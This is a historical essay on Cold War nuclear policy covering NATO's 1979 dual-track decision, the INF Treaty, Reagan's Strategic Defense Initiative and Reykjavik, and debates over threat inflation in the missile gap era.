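NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and approved what is known as the dual-track decision. Their communiqué, NATO (1979), announced 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. Cruise missiles are small pilotless jets that fly low and take hours to reach a distant target. The United States would withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe, and the 572 new ones would fit within the reduced total. The ministers also proposed talks on equal, verifiable limits for American and Soviet missiles of this type, and promised to review how many missiles NATO needed in light of the talks' results.

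The 572 missiles were meant to make it harder for the United States to stay out of a war in Europe. The planners wanted more than a token force, but they deliberately stayed far below the 3,900 Soviet warheads they expected in this category by the mid-1980s. Raymond Garthoff explained that matching the Soviet force could also have had a decoupling effect, because it might have suggested that NATO could fight a nuclear war within Europe without needing the American ICBMs and submarines.

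West Germany refused to be the only country on the continent to take the new missiles, so the planners divided the cruise missiles among Britain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany, which would also take all the Pershing IIs. Denmark proposed a six-month delay during which NATO would demand a Soviet freeze, but its proposal found no support. The Dutch wanted to approve production but leave deployment until after the talks. American officials answered that Congress would not pay for missiles that nobody had agreed to accept. Belgium and the Netherlands put off their final decisions on taking the missiles.

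British diplomats feared that governments would use the talks as an excuse not to deploy the missiles, but State Department officials wrote that West Germany needed arms control as a "cover" for supporting them. The offer to negotiate therefore had a domestic political purpose from the start, though the ministers also said they wanted to prevent an arms race in Europe.

Moscow had chances to prevent the decision. In June 1979 Schmidt suggested to Gromyko and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that NATO might not deploy if the SS-20s carried fewer warheads in total than the missiles they replaced. Kosygin took the idea to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Ustinov resisted it, and Schmidt never got an answer. In October Brezhnev offered to reduce medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed nothing new, but he left open whether the SS-20 deployments would continue.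 Burr writes that some people in Moscow saw NATO's decision as the "last drop", after which they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan.

### Why the Pershing II alarmed Moscow

Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that a Pershing II could reach Moscow in five minutes, compared with half an hour for an ICBM. He said this was "like holding a gun to our head" and raised the risk that an accident or a technical fault would start a war.

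With one warhead each, 108 Pershing IIs could have destroyed only a small part of the Soviet Union's roughly 1,400 missile silos. Soviet leaders worried more about a decapitation strike, an attack on the people and command centres that would order retaliation. According to Danilevich, Soviet planners came to rely on launch under attack, and a five-minute flight left almost no time to confirm a warning and decide whether to launch.

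American specialists, including the diplomat Jack Matlock, thought the Pershing II lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack. Savranskaya and Blanton write that the Soviets never believed them. NATO planners had praised the missile for its ability to hit "time-urgent targets", which Burr takes to mean Soviet missile sites. He thinks the planners may have considered pre-emptive attacks, though these would have been hard to carry out.

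The SS-20 gave Western Europeans about six minutes of warning, so NATO could say that Moscow now faced the same short warning time that Bonn had faced for years. But the SS-20 could not reach Washington. Soviet leaders saw the American missiles as an addition to forces that could already destroy their country, while NATO saw them as ending a "sanctuary" from which the Soviet Union could attack Europe. This was an especially severe security dilemma because each side responded to a short warning time by reducing the other's.

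### Talks, marches and a walk in the woods

Formal talks opened in November 1981, two years after NATO's offer. The ministers had planned to include the talks in a third round of SALT. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE Moscow telegram 456 to FCO* reports that Brezhnev told Schmidt medium-range missiles belonged in that round, and that the American failure to ratify SALT II was blocking it. Paul Nitze, who had campaigned against SALT II, led the American delegation to the 1981 talks.

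That month Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would deploy none of its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own. Critics considered it unserious because only the Soviet Union had any to dismantle. Dutch and West German officials had discussed the idea in 1979, but Carter's administration kept explicit mention of it out of NATO's decision for fear of stopping the deployment. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, liked the idea because he thought it would help the deployment. If Moscow refused, he argued, the Europeans would have to accept the missiles.

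In July 1982 Nitze tried to break the deadlock without authority from Washington. On a walk in the mountains near Geneva, which gives ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016) its title, he and the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would hold one SS-20 each, with 225 warheads in all, and the American launchers would hold four cruise missiles each, or 300 in all. NATO would give up the Pershing II. Officials in Washington objected to giving up their fast missile while Moscow kept its own, and Moscow also rejected the plan. The compromise would have kept the Pershing II, the weapon Soviet leaders feared most, out of Europe, and left Western Europe facing less than a third of the SS-20 warheads it faced a year later.

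NATO's four-year timetable gave opponents of the missiles time to organise. In October 1981 about 250,000 people marched in Bonn, a similar number in London, and 200,000 each in Brussels and Rome. In November up to 400,000 marched in Amsterdam. In 1983 more than a million people protested across West Germany, and 200,000 of them formed a human chain 108 kilometres long. Many protesters opposed the SS-20 as well as the American missiles, and West German activists stressed that a war would destroy both Germanys. Their fear was mainly of a shared catastrophe, and they doubted that more missiles could reduce it.

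Polls found steady majorities against deployment in all five host countries, but at least 68 per cent in each also considered NATO membership essential. Schmidt lost power in October 1982, partly because his own party had turned against the missiles. In the election that followed, West German parties that supported deployment won 56 per cent of the vote. Italy, Britain and the Netherlands also elected governments that favoured it. According to Cary, Soviet leaders had come to count on the peace movement to stop the missiles. The size of the marches made this expectation reasonable, but Soviet leaders misjudged how people would vote.

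The first missiles arrived in Britain, Italy and West Germany in November 1983. That month NATO also held an exercise, Able Archer 83, while Soviet intelligence was watching for signs of a first strike. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, as Moscow had decided to do months earlier, and the talks did not resume until March 1985.

### How the treaty came about

Gorbachev took office that month. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, beginning with the medium-range missiles in Europe and half of the long-range weapons. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, which took it less seriously than Gorbachev did. The General Staff thought Washington would almost certainly refuse, and that if it accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces.

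At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted the zero option for Europe and dropped the demand to count British and French weapons, but he made this conditional on limits on Reagan's planned missile defence. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the two issues, arguing that a quick agreement on medium-range missiles was the only way to reach a larger treaty while Reagan was still president. The Politburo agreed the next day.

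In April Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. He and his foreign minister made this decision without Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, who opposed it. Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The concession was smaller than its critics implied, because a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres. Soviet experts knew this and recommended not telling the Americans.

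Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy them. The table compares it with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Soviet missiles | American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, June 1979 | SS-20s with fewer warheads than the missiles they replaced | none |
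| Brezhnev, October 1979 | a reduced number in the western Soviet Union | none |
| NATO, December 1979 | equal limits | equal limits, with up to 572 planned |
| Reagan, November 1981 | none | none |
| Nitze and Kvitsinsky, July 1982 | 75 SS-20s in Europe | 300 cruise missiles, no Pershing IIs |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | none (1,846 destroyed) | none (846 destroyed) |

### Whether the buildup forced the treaty

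Cary credits the reversal to the dual-track decision rather than the peace movement. Several Soviet witnesses support him. Gorbachev said his government had concluded that deploying the SS-20 was a mistake because it had allowed the United States to install the Pershing II. Danilevich said the military was "forced to accept this plan on terms not favorable to us". According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet officers were angry over the Oka but supported the treaty because it removed the American missiles they considered most dangerous. If the United States had not deployed those missiles, Gorbachev would have had to ask the officers to give up the SS-20 without getting anything in return.

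The timing counts against the stronger claim that the missiles forced Moscow to agree. NATO's planners had expected the deployment programme to bring the Soviet Union into serious negotiations, but Moscow refused to negotiate for more than a year after the first missiles arrived. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made his government less willing to compromise. Soviet leaders had feared the Pershing II from the beginning, but only Gorbachev accepted the zero option.

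Fear of the Pershing II also cannot explain all of Gorbachev's concessions. He agreed to scrap more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including the SS-20s in Asia, and to let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases. He wanted to ease the burden of the arms race on the Soviet economy, and he trusted Reagan more after two summits. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that he accepted the treaty's unequal terms because he saw it as a first step towards ending the Cold War.

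The deployment was therefore probably necessary for a treaty on these terms, but the treaty also required a change of Soviet leader. In the meantime, both sides lived for four years with missiles that left only minutes to judge whether a warning was real. No one can say how close that came to causing a war, and any assessment of this route to the treaty should include the risk. NATO also had some luck. Weinberger had backed the zero option because a Soviet refusal would help get the missiles into Europe, and nobody in 1981 could have known that a later Soviet leader would accept the proposal.

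## Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1987

On 23 March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced a research programme into ways of shooting down ballistic missiles in flight. His administration named it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and the press called it Star Wars. Reagan hoped it would make nuclear weapons useless, so that both superpowers could give them up. Soviet leaders thought it might help the United States carry out a first strike. In October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a deal to abolish their nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on how much SDI testing to allow.

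### Reagan's dislike of mutual vulnerability

Each superpower could destroy the other and neither could protect itself. Many strategists believed this mutual vulnerability kept the peace, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 had preserved it by limiting missile defences. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, Reagan saw it as two men pointing cocked pistols at each other. He also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. James Graham Wilson, the State Department historian who compiled the official volume of documents on SDI, at first doubted that Reagan meant this, but the records convinced him. His *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025) quotes the minutes of a December 1984 meeting, which give the president's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

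The people who encouraged Reagan to pursue missile defence had different aims. Edward Teller, the physicist who had sat on the advisory board behind Team B, made the case to him for new defensive weapons in September 1982. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, worried about stalled arms talks and the popular campaign for a nuclear freeze. He thought a defensive programme would win support from both parties and might be useful in negotiations. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, believed the search for a safe base for the MX missile had reached a dead end. In an interview with GBH, he said the United States should use its lead in technology to "shift to our strength and play to their weakness".

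Watkins persuaded the other Joint Chiefs on 5 February 1983, and they took the idea to Reagan over lunch six days later. Watkins's prepared text was cautious, stating that complete protection of the population was impossible and that the country was not ready for a crash programme. Reagan understood the idea as something more ambitious, and in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day he called it a "super idea" and imagined a weapon that could make nuclear weapons obsolete.

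The White House then shared the plan with only a small group. Time reports that the secretaries of state and defense learned the details only in mid-March, and that there was no real policy debate. A normal review would have brought out objections before the president publicly committed to the plan.

### The speech of 23 March

About 80 per cent of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) dealt with the need to rearm against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). Reagan told viewers that Soviet weapons could destroy "virtually all of our missiles on the ground", the claim behind the "window of vulnerability". He said the Soviet Union had 1,300 medium-range warheads and the United States had none, showed aerial photographs of Soviet equipment in Cuba and Nicaragua, and asked Congress not to cut his defence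 budget.

Near the end of his March 1983 speech, Reagan turned to missile defense. He asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" and called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that the work would probably take decades, and promised to keep to the ABM Treaty.

Reagan expressed fear of a rival for most of the speech, then turned in the last part to a catastrophe that threatened everyone. But even for this shared danger, he proposed a programme that the United States would carry out alone. He believed that a working defence could lead to an agreement to abolish missiles, because countries would have little reason to keep ones that could not get through. Until then he intended to keep modernising American nuclear forces. He admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like "an aggressive policy", but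 answered only that he did not seek superiority.

Reagan's officials found it hard to reconcile SDI with deep reductions in nuclear weapons. In a note dictated in February 1985 and published by the Office of the Historian, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam called both "articles of faith with the President". Paul Nitze, who by then advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz, tried to combine them in a three-stage plan. The superpowers would cut their nuclear forces sharply over ten years, then rely increasingly on non-nuclear defences, and might eventually eliminate nuclear weapons.

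### Lasers, interceptors and decoys

SDI's planners wanted to attack missiles at three stages of flight:

- **Boost phase:** For a few minutes the rocket's engines burn brightly, which makes it easy to see, and one hit destroys all the warheads on board. But the defender needs weapons in space or ones that can reach space very quickly.
- **Mid-course phase:** The warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. Because there is no air to slow light objects, balloons and other decoys travel along with them.
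- **Terminal phase:** Air slows the lighter decoys as they fall, but the defender has very little time left and needs interceptors near each target.

Several defensive layers could in principle stop many more warheads than one. If each of three layers stopped 80 per cent of what reached it, about 50 warheads would get through from an attack of 6,400, roughly the number the Soviet Union planned to have on its ICBMs. If each layer stopped only half, 800 would get through. The later layers also depend on the first, because each missile that survives the boost phase may release ten warheads and many decoys for the next layer to sort out.

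The Nautilus Institute (2012) has published a document from the period that lists lasers, particle beams, missiles and rail guns as the main space-based technologies under study. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, reported in 1987 on the lasers and particle beams for the American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists. Their study group compared what laboratories had achieved with what a missile defence would need:

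| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | over 200 kilowatts | at least 100 times the power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | at least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser, which fires pulses of ultraviolet light | about 10 kilojoules a pulse | at least 10,000 times the energy |
| X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion | demonstrated | military usefulness unproven |

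The group concluded that it would take at least ten years of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work well enough and survive an attack. It also thought that developing decoys or attacking the defences in space might be easier and cheaper for the Soviet Union than building the weapons would be for the United States.

Supporters of SDI thought the physicists' study was too pessimistic. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that the physicists had treated all lasers alike and had overlooked recent progress, especially with particle beams. The first complaint was wrong, since the physicists had given a separate estimate for each type of laser. The second was more reasonable, but faster progress with one component would not have been enough, because the physicists had found that many parts needed large improvements and would all have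 to work together.

### Nitze's two tests

In February 1985 Nitze said that the United States should not deploy a missile defence unless it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin". Time quoted him as saying that a vulnerable defence would be a "tempting" target for a first strike, and that the Soviet Union would build more missiles if they cost less than the extra defences needed to stop them.

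The administration adopted both tests in the US State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Daniel Graham, a former Team B member who now led a group campaigning for missile defence, complained that the tests were meant to end SDI. William Burns, a general who had worked with Nitze, answered that they would prevent only a premature deployment. *The Strategic Concept*, another chapter of Nitze's biography, records both opinions. Burns was right that a good design could pass the tests, but no one had produced such a design.

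The problem became clearer when the administration considered an early deployment without lasers. According to a 1987 press report in a collection from the Reagan Library (2025), officials assumed that 7,000 to 10,000 interceptors in orbit could destroy most of the Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. That many were needed because most would be over other parts of the world when the Soviet Union launched. The Soviet Union had roughly 650 of these missiles, so the plan called for about 11 to 15 interceptors per missile. For each missile the Soviet Union added, the United States would have to build and launch another 11 to 15 interceptors for less than the cost of that missile.

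Cost estimates differed widely. A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only one or two per cent as much as SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called this estimate extreme and argued that new technology had removed cost as a reason to oppose the programme. Neither side could know the actual costs, because there was no finished system to price.

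The administration at first expected to spend about $26 billion on SDI over six years. According to The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, Congress cut the 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion and was likely to cut the next one from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less. Watkins recalled that about two-thirds of the first SDI budget went to projects the armed services already had. According to the Center for History and New Media, the program had cost more than $60 billion by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

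### Why a leaky shield looked dangerous

A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop most of the warheads that survived an American first strike. For example, if the Soviet Union had 2,000 warheads and an American first strike destroyed three-quarters of them, a shield that could stop up to 400 might stop all but 100 of those left.

| Situation | Soviet warheads fired | Stopped | Hitting the United States |
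|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union strikes first | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| United States strikes first, without a shield | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| United States strikes first, with the shield | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| The same after the Soviet Union halves its force | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The shield can stop 400 warheads, which is a fifth of the Soviet first strike but four-fifths of the retaliation. To land 500 warheads again, the Soviet Union would need 900 to survive. It could build 1,600 more, if a quarter of its warheads still survived, or keep its original 2,000 and protect them well enough for 45 per cent to survive. The last row shows why Moscow wanted to limit defences before it cut its missiles. A shield that could stop only part of the retaliation from a large force might stop all of it from a smaller one.

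Soviet silos were vulnerable to attack, and the United States was adding more accurate missiles. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, writes that Soviet leaders saw SDI, the new long-range forces and the missiles going to Europe as a coordinated attempt to change the balance. There is no evidence that Reagan was considering a first strike, and even a hundred nuclear explosions would have been a disaster for the United States.

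American officials applied the same reasoning to Soviet defences. In an estimate covering 1983, the intelligence agencies judged that Moscow would value such defences for "reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". The State Department made a similar argument in its 1985 report, while insisting that American defences would "threaten no one".

### What Soviet planners did

Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's speech within days, but at first they did little else about it. The commission overseeing the arms industry planned roughly 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found that none of them concerned SDI. Another commission, under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

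The Soviet arms industry was more enthusiastic, because SDI gave it an argument for its own projects. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, D-20 for ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. They were supposed to provide the technology for a layered defence by 1995, but the leadership did not commit to deploying one. Most of the projects already existed. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet space launcher and satellite programme, including the Mir space station.

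Skif, an anti-satellite laser begun in 1976, shows how Soviet priorities changed. In 1985 the leadership ordered the industry to fly a mock-up as soon as possible. By February 1987 Soviet officials were worried about how the flight would look in arms talks and cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket took off on 15 May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

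Soviet planners turned instead to cheaper ways of defeating an American missile defence. Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and in July 1987 the Defense Council, a senior body for military policy, received detailed plans. Engineers proposed to shorten the boost phase, spin missiles so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, add better decoys, and attack American satellites. One design split an SS-18 into eight separate second stages early in flight, giving the defence eight targets instead of one.

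The Soviet government did not put the missile countermeasures into service. It intended them as insurance in case talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. But some of the work survived, including a gliding warhead designed to avoid missile defences, which engineers tested in 1990 and Russia tested again in 2004.

### Reykjavik

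When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered a 50 per cent cut in long-range nuclear weapons and the removal of both countries' medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep work on space-based defences inside laboratories. American officials had expected the meeting only to prepare for a later summit.

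By the last afternoon at Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. According to the US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), Reagan wanted to eliminate ballistic missiles within ten years, while Gorbachev wanted to eliminate all long-range weapons, including bombers. Reagan then said it would be fine with him "if we eliminated all nuclear weapons". Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

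Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to limit SDI testing to the laboratory. Reagan argued that the Soviet Union had nothing to fear because nuclear missiles would be gone before anyone deployed a defence. He wanted SDI as insurance against a future "madman" who built new ones, and had offered to share the technology. Gorbachev was worried about the ten years in between, when Soviet forces would be shrinking and the United States could be testing a shield in space. He did not believe the offer to share, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. His adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust".

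Domestic politics made compromise harder. Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and that his conservative critics were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that if he accepted testing outside the laboratory, people at home would call him a fool. The meeting ended without an agreement.

The dispute looks less important in hindsight. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that Gorbachev's scientists had already told him the Soviet Union could defeat missile defences cheaply. By 30 October he was prepared to allow tests in the air and on the ground, though still not in space. If the American Physical Society's study group was right, ten years of research might only have shown whether lasers and particle beams were worth building.

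An agreement would have faced other obstacles. When Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs to study a world without ballistic missiles, the army alone wanted $180 billion to speed up the modernisation of its ground forces. Wilson reports that the Chiefs concluded the United States could eliminate the missiles by 1996 without added risk or without added cost, "but not both". SDI prevented the two leaders from signing an agreement at Reykjavik, but no one can say whether their governments would have carried it out.

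### Whether SDI produced Soviet concessions

Two days after the summit, White House staff drafted talking points, quoted by the Office of the Historian, in which they credited SDI with bringing Moscow back to the negotiating table and called it the "necessary lever" for deep cuts. Watkins said much the same. The timing gives this claim some support. In November 1984, a year after walking out of the earlier talks, Moscow agreed to new ones that covered space weapons. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large cuts and made limits on SDI his main condition.

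Podvig argues that Soviet documents contradict this account. Moscow returned to the talks without significantly changing its 1983 positions, and its internal estimates did not cover SDI specifically until about 1985. Soviet leaders had long believed that they could not cut missiles unless both sides limited defences. If SDI had been their greatest worry, they could have offered concessions on missiles in exchange for limits on the programme, but Podvig found no sign that they ever considered this. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev was trying to remove an obstacle to cuts he already wanted, and he withdrew his offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

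Another popular claim, that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, has even less support. The most expensive projects in the Soviet response had begun before 1983, and most of the others never got beyond paper studies. Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it substantially increased military spending.

In February 1987 the Soviet Union stopped tying an agreement on medium-range missiles to SDI, which opened the way to the INF Treaty. By the Washington summit that December, it had effectively dropped the issue. Supporters of SDI can argue that Reagan's firmness worked. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders gave way because they had become confident in their countermeasures. The detailed plans for these were not ready until July, so they cannot explain the February decision, but the scientists' earlier advice might. Podvig relies mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defence official,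 which are better evidence about weapons programmes than about Gorbachev's private fears.

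## Who gained from alarm: elections, contractors and military services

Many people who warned about Soviet weapons stood to gain if Americans believed them. Critics often accuse them of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the available evidence supports. But someone who does this may be lying, may believe the claim because it is convenient, or may be mistaken.

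If an official lied, his private papers from the time should contradict his public statements. Someone with a motivated belief is sincere but too easily accepts evidence that suits him, so his errors keep favouring his interests and last longer than the evidence justifies. An honest mistake should also appear among people with nothing to gain, and should shrink as the evidence improves.

### The 1960 campaign

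Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the bomber hearings, was preparing to run for president by 1958 and became one of the most outspoken figures on the missile gap. Senator John F. Kennedy also raised the issue, blaming "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for the country's position, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum.

Part of the dispute came from comparing unlike numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that the Soviet figure was the number of missiles Moscow could deploy, while the American figure was the number Washington planned to deploy. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the latest estimate described what the Soviet Union would probably do. This made the comparison fairer but also shrank the gap in an election year. Senator Lyndon Johnson, another contender for the Democratic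 nomination, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. CIA director Allen Dulles told Johnson's hearing that the intelligence agencies also had better evidence.

Democrats suspected the administration of playing down the danger to protect its record. Howard Stoertz, an official who often accompanied Dulles, remembered preparing a chart to prove that the agency "had not cooked the books for the election", according to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a history of the CIA's briefings.

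Day's *Of myths and missiles* refutes the popular story that Kennedy sounded the alarm because nobody had shown him the secret estimates. Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on 23 July 1960, and Soviet missiles were among the subjects. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The White House at first refused to let Gates brief him, but relented by the end of August.

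There is also little evidence that Kennedy knew there was no gap and lied. According to the National Security Archive, Dulles kept closely to the official estimates, which were alarming. One from February 1960 warned that 1961 would be the Soviet Union's "most favorable opportunity" to gain a decided advantage. That August the CIA expected 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In late 1957 the United States had planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. Those figures gave Kennedy grounds for saying in a debate that "by '61-2-3 they will be outnumbering us in missiles". The Army and Navy estimate of 50 Soviet ICBMs would have given him much less support.

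He sometimes went further than the estimates did. According to dwkcommentaries' *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles, 1960-1962*, he warned on 12 September that the danger would grow as the Russians increased their missile lead. This implied that they already had a substantial lead, but most of the agencies estimated that they had about ten missiles in service.

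General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, gave Kennedy a military briefing that month. In *Earle G. Wheeler Oral History Interview* (1964), he recalled that it lasted about 40 minutes and that telephone calls about the campaign kept interrupting it. Kennedy questioned the comparison of Soviet and American missiles and asked, "General, don't you have any doubting Thomases in the Pentagon?" Wheeler replied that there were lots. His account does not make clear whether Kennedy suspected the briefing of overstating the Soviet force or understating it.

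Day suggested that historians compare Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefings to see whether he toned them down. Kennedy raised the missile lag on 26 August and again on 12 and 14 September, all after Dulles first briefed him, and in October he was on television still predicting a Soviet lead. Wheeler thought Kennedy pressed the subject less vigorously after their meeting, but he also remembered the campaign shifting to the question of which candidate had more experience, which would explain the change equally well. These records show that Kennedy chose the most frightening reading of a disputed estimate and left out the dispute, but they don't show that he thought the gap was false in 1960.

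Eisenhower could not easily answer him, because the best evidence came from the secret U-2 flights and a radar in Turkey. After the election, in his last State of the Union message on 12 January 1961, he said the bomber gap had always been "a fiction" and that the missile gap showed every sign of being the same.

In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, Preble (2004) argues that Kennedy owed his victory largely to fears of a missile gap. Burkee (2004) reports that 47 per cent of Americans in 1960 believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and rockets. But Kennedy won by fewer than 120,000 votes out of about 68 million, a margin so small that almost any issue could have decided the result.

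In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The Republican National Committee's newspaper called the supposed gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify its military buildup. Within months Congress had approved increases that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. McNamara's admission makes a planned deception less likely, because it weakened the best public argument for the increases just before the administration requested them.

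### The Committee on the Present Danger

On 11 November 1976, nine days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, a group of former officials, scholars and labour leaders launched the Committee on the Present Danger. It warned of a Soviet "drive for dominance" and called for higher defence spending. Podvig writes that many of those who saw the new Soviet missiles as proof that Moscow wanted a first-strike capability belonged to this committee or similar groups. The committee's members campaigned against the SALT II treaty. Ronald Reagan joined its board in 1979, and after winning the 1980 election he appointed dozens of its members to his administration.

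The new jobs are weak evidence that the members had said things they did not believe. Paul Nitze had been making much the same argument since 1950, under presidents of both parties, and his gloomy views may have kept him out of Carter's government. The committee also had a policy of refusing money from defence contractors. It is more plausible that members believed what they wanted to believe, at least those who had served on Team B, because that panel had found ways to discount almost any evidence of Soviet moderation.

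The committee's influence on voters is hard to measure. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defence rose from about a quarter in 1978 to more than half in 1980. Between those two surveys, Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Either event would probably have raised support for defence spending without the committee's help.

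### Contractors and votes in Congress

The clearest case of a contractor trying to influence a missile estimate involved Thomas Lanphier, a famous wartime pilot. He had been Symington's assistant when Symington ran the Air Force, and by 1958 he worked for the president of Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. According to Fred Kaplan's account in Bird and Bird, Lanphier told Symington that the CIA was badly undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington took him to see Dulles on 6 August 1958. Dulles said the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, and he had an Air Force colonel look into Lanphier's claim, but the colonel found nothing to support it. Lanphier's sources had probably also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

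Lanphier then made a better argument, based on Convair's experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable. If the Soviet Union had carried out only six, it could not have 100 ICBMs ready by 1959 or 1960, so either the count of tests or the official forecast had to be wrong. Lanphier thought the count was wrong, but his technical knowledge helped to expose the error in the forecast, which Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted over the following months. Lanphier's company stood to gain from a large Soviet programme, but he took his claim to the official best able to check it, which suggests that he believed it.

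Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about such interests in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. He told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought," by what he called the military-industrial complex. The words "or unsought" allow for companies and officers who distort policy without meaning to. He also said the country needed both a large military and an arms industry. The Boston Globe's *Power couple* (2010) connects his scepticism with the missile gap, over which he had lost the public's trust on national security despite having been a five-star general. The address did not mention the gap, and Eisenhower had his own interest in defending the budgets his critics had called too small.

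Political scientists have found only modest evidence that the jobs contractors provided led members of Congress to vote for weapons built in their own districts. In a 1974 study of Senate votes on missile defence, Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found that senators' general ideology predicted their votes much better than the economic benefit to their states did. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of the B-1 bomber and James Lindsay's 1990 study of votes on several strategic weapons also found ideology more important than local spending. Symington opposed the missile defence programme in 1969, although one of its contractors, McDonnell Douglas, was based in his home state of Missouri.

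These studies probably understate the effect of the money. Contractors spread their work over many states, so most members had something to gain and comparing them reveals little. Places with many defence jobs also tend to elect conservatives, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the jobs from that of ideology. And roll-call votes take place after the services and a few committees have decided which weapons to propose.

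### The services and their estimates

The Air Force usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, and it also bought most of the weapons meant to match them. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest estimates of Soviet ICBMs. This pattern is good evidence that interests mattered, but the numbers also show that interests cannot explain the whole error. The table compares the August 1960 forecasts for mid-1963 with the later count of 91 launchers:

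| Agency | Forecast | Overestimate | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | 609 | a large Soviet force justified more American missiles |
| CIA | 400 | 309 | no missiles of its own |
| Army and Navy | 200 | 109 | a small Soviet force left more money for other weapons |

The CIA had no missile budget to defend, but its error was still about half as large as the Air Force's. Even the services that stood to gain from a low figure estimated more than double the real number. Kaplan argues that nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack American forces, and so expected them to build whatever that required.

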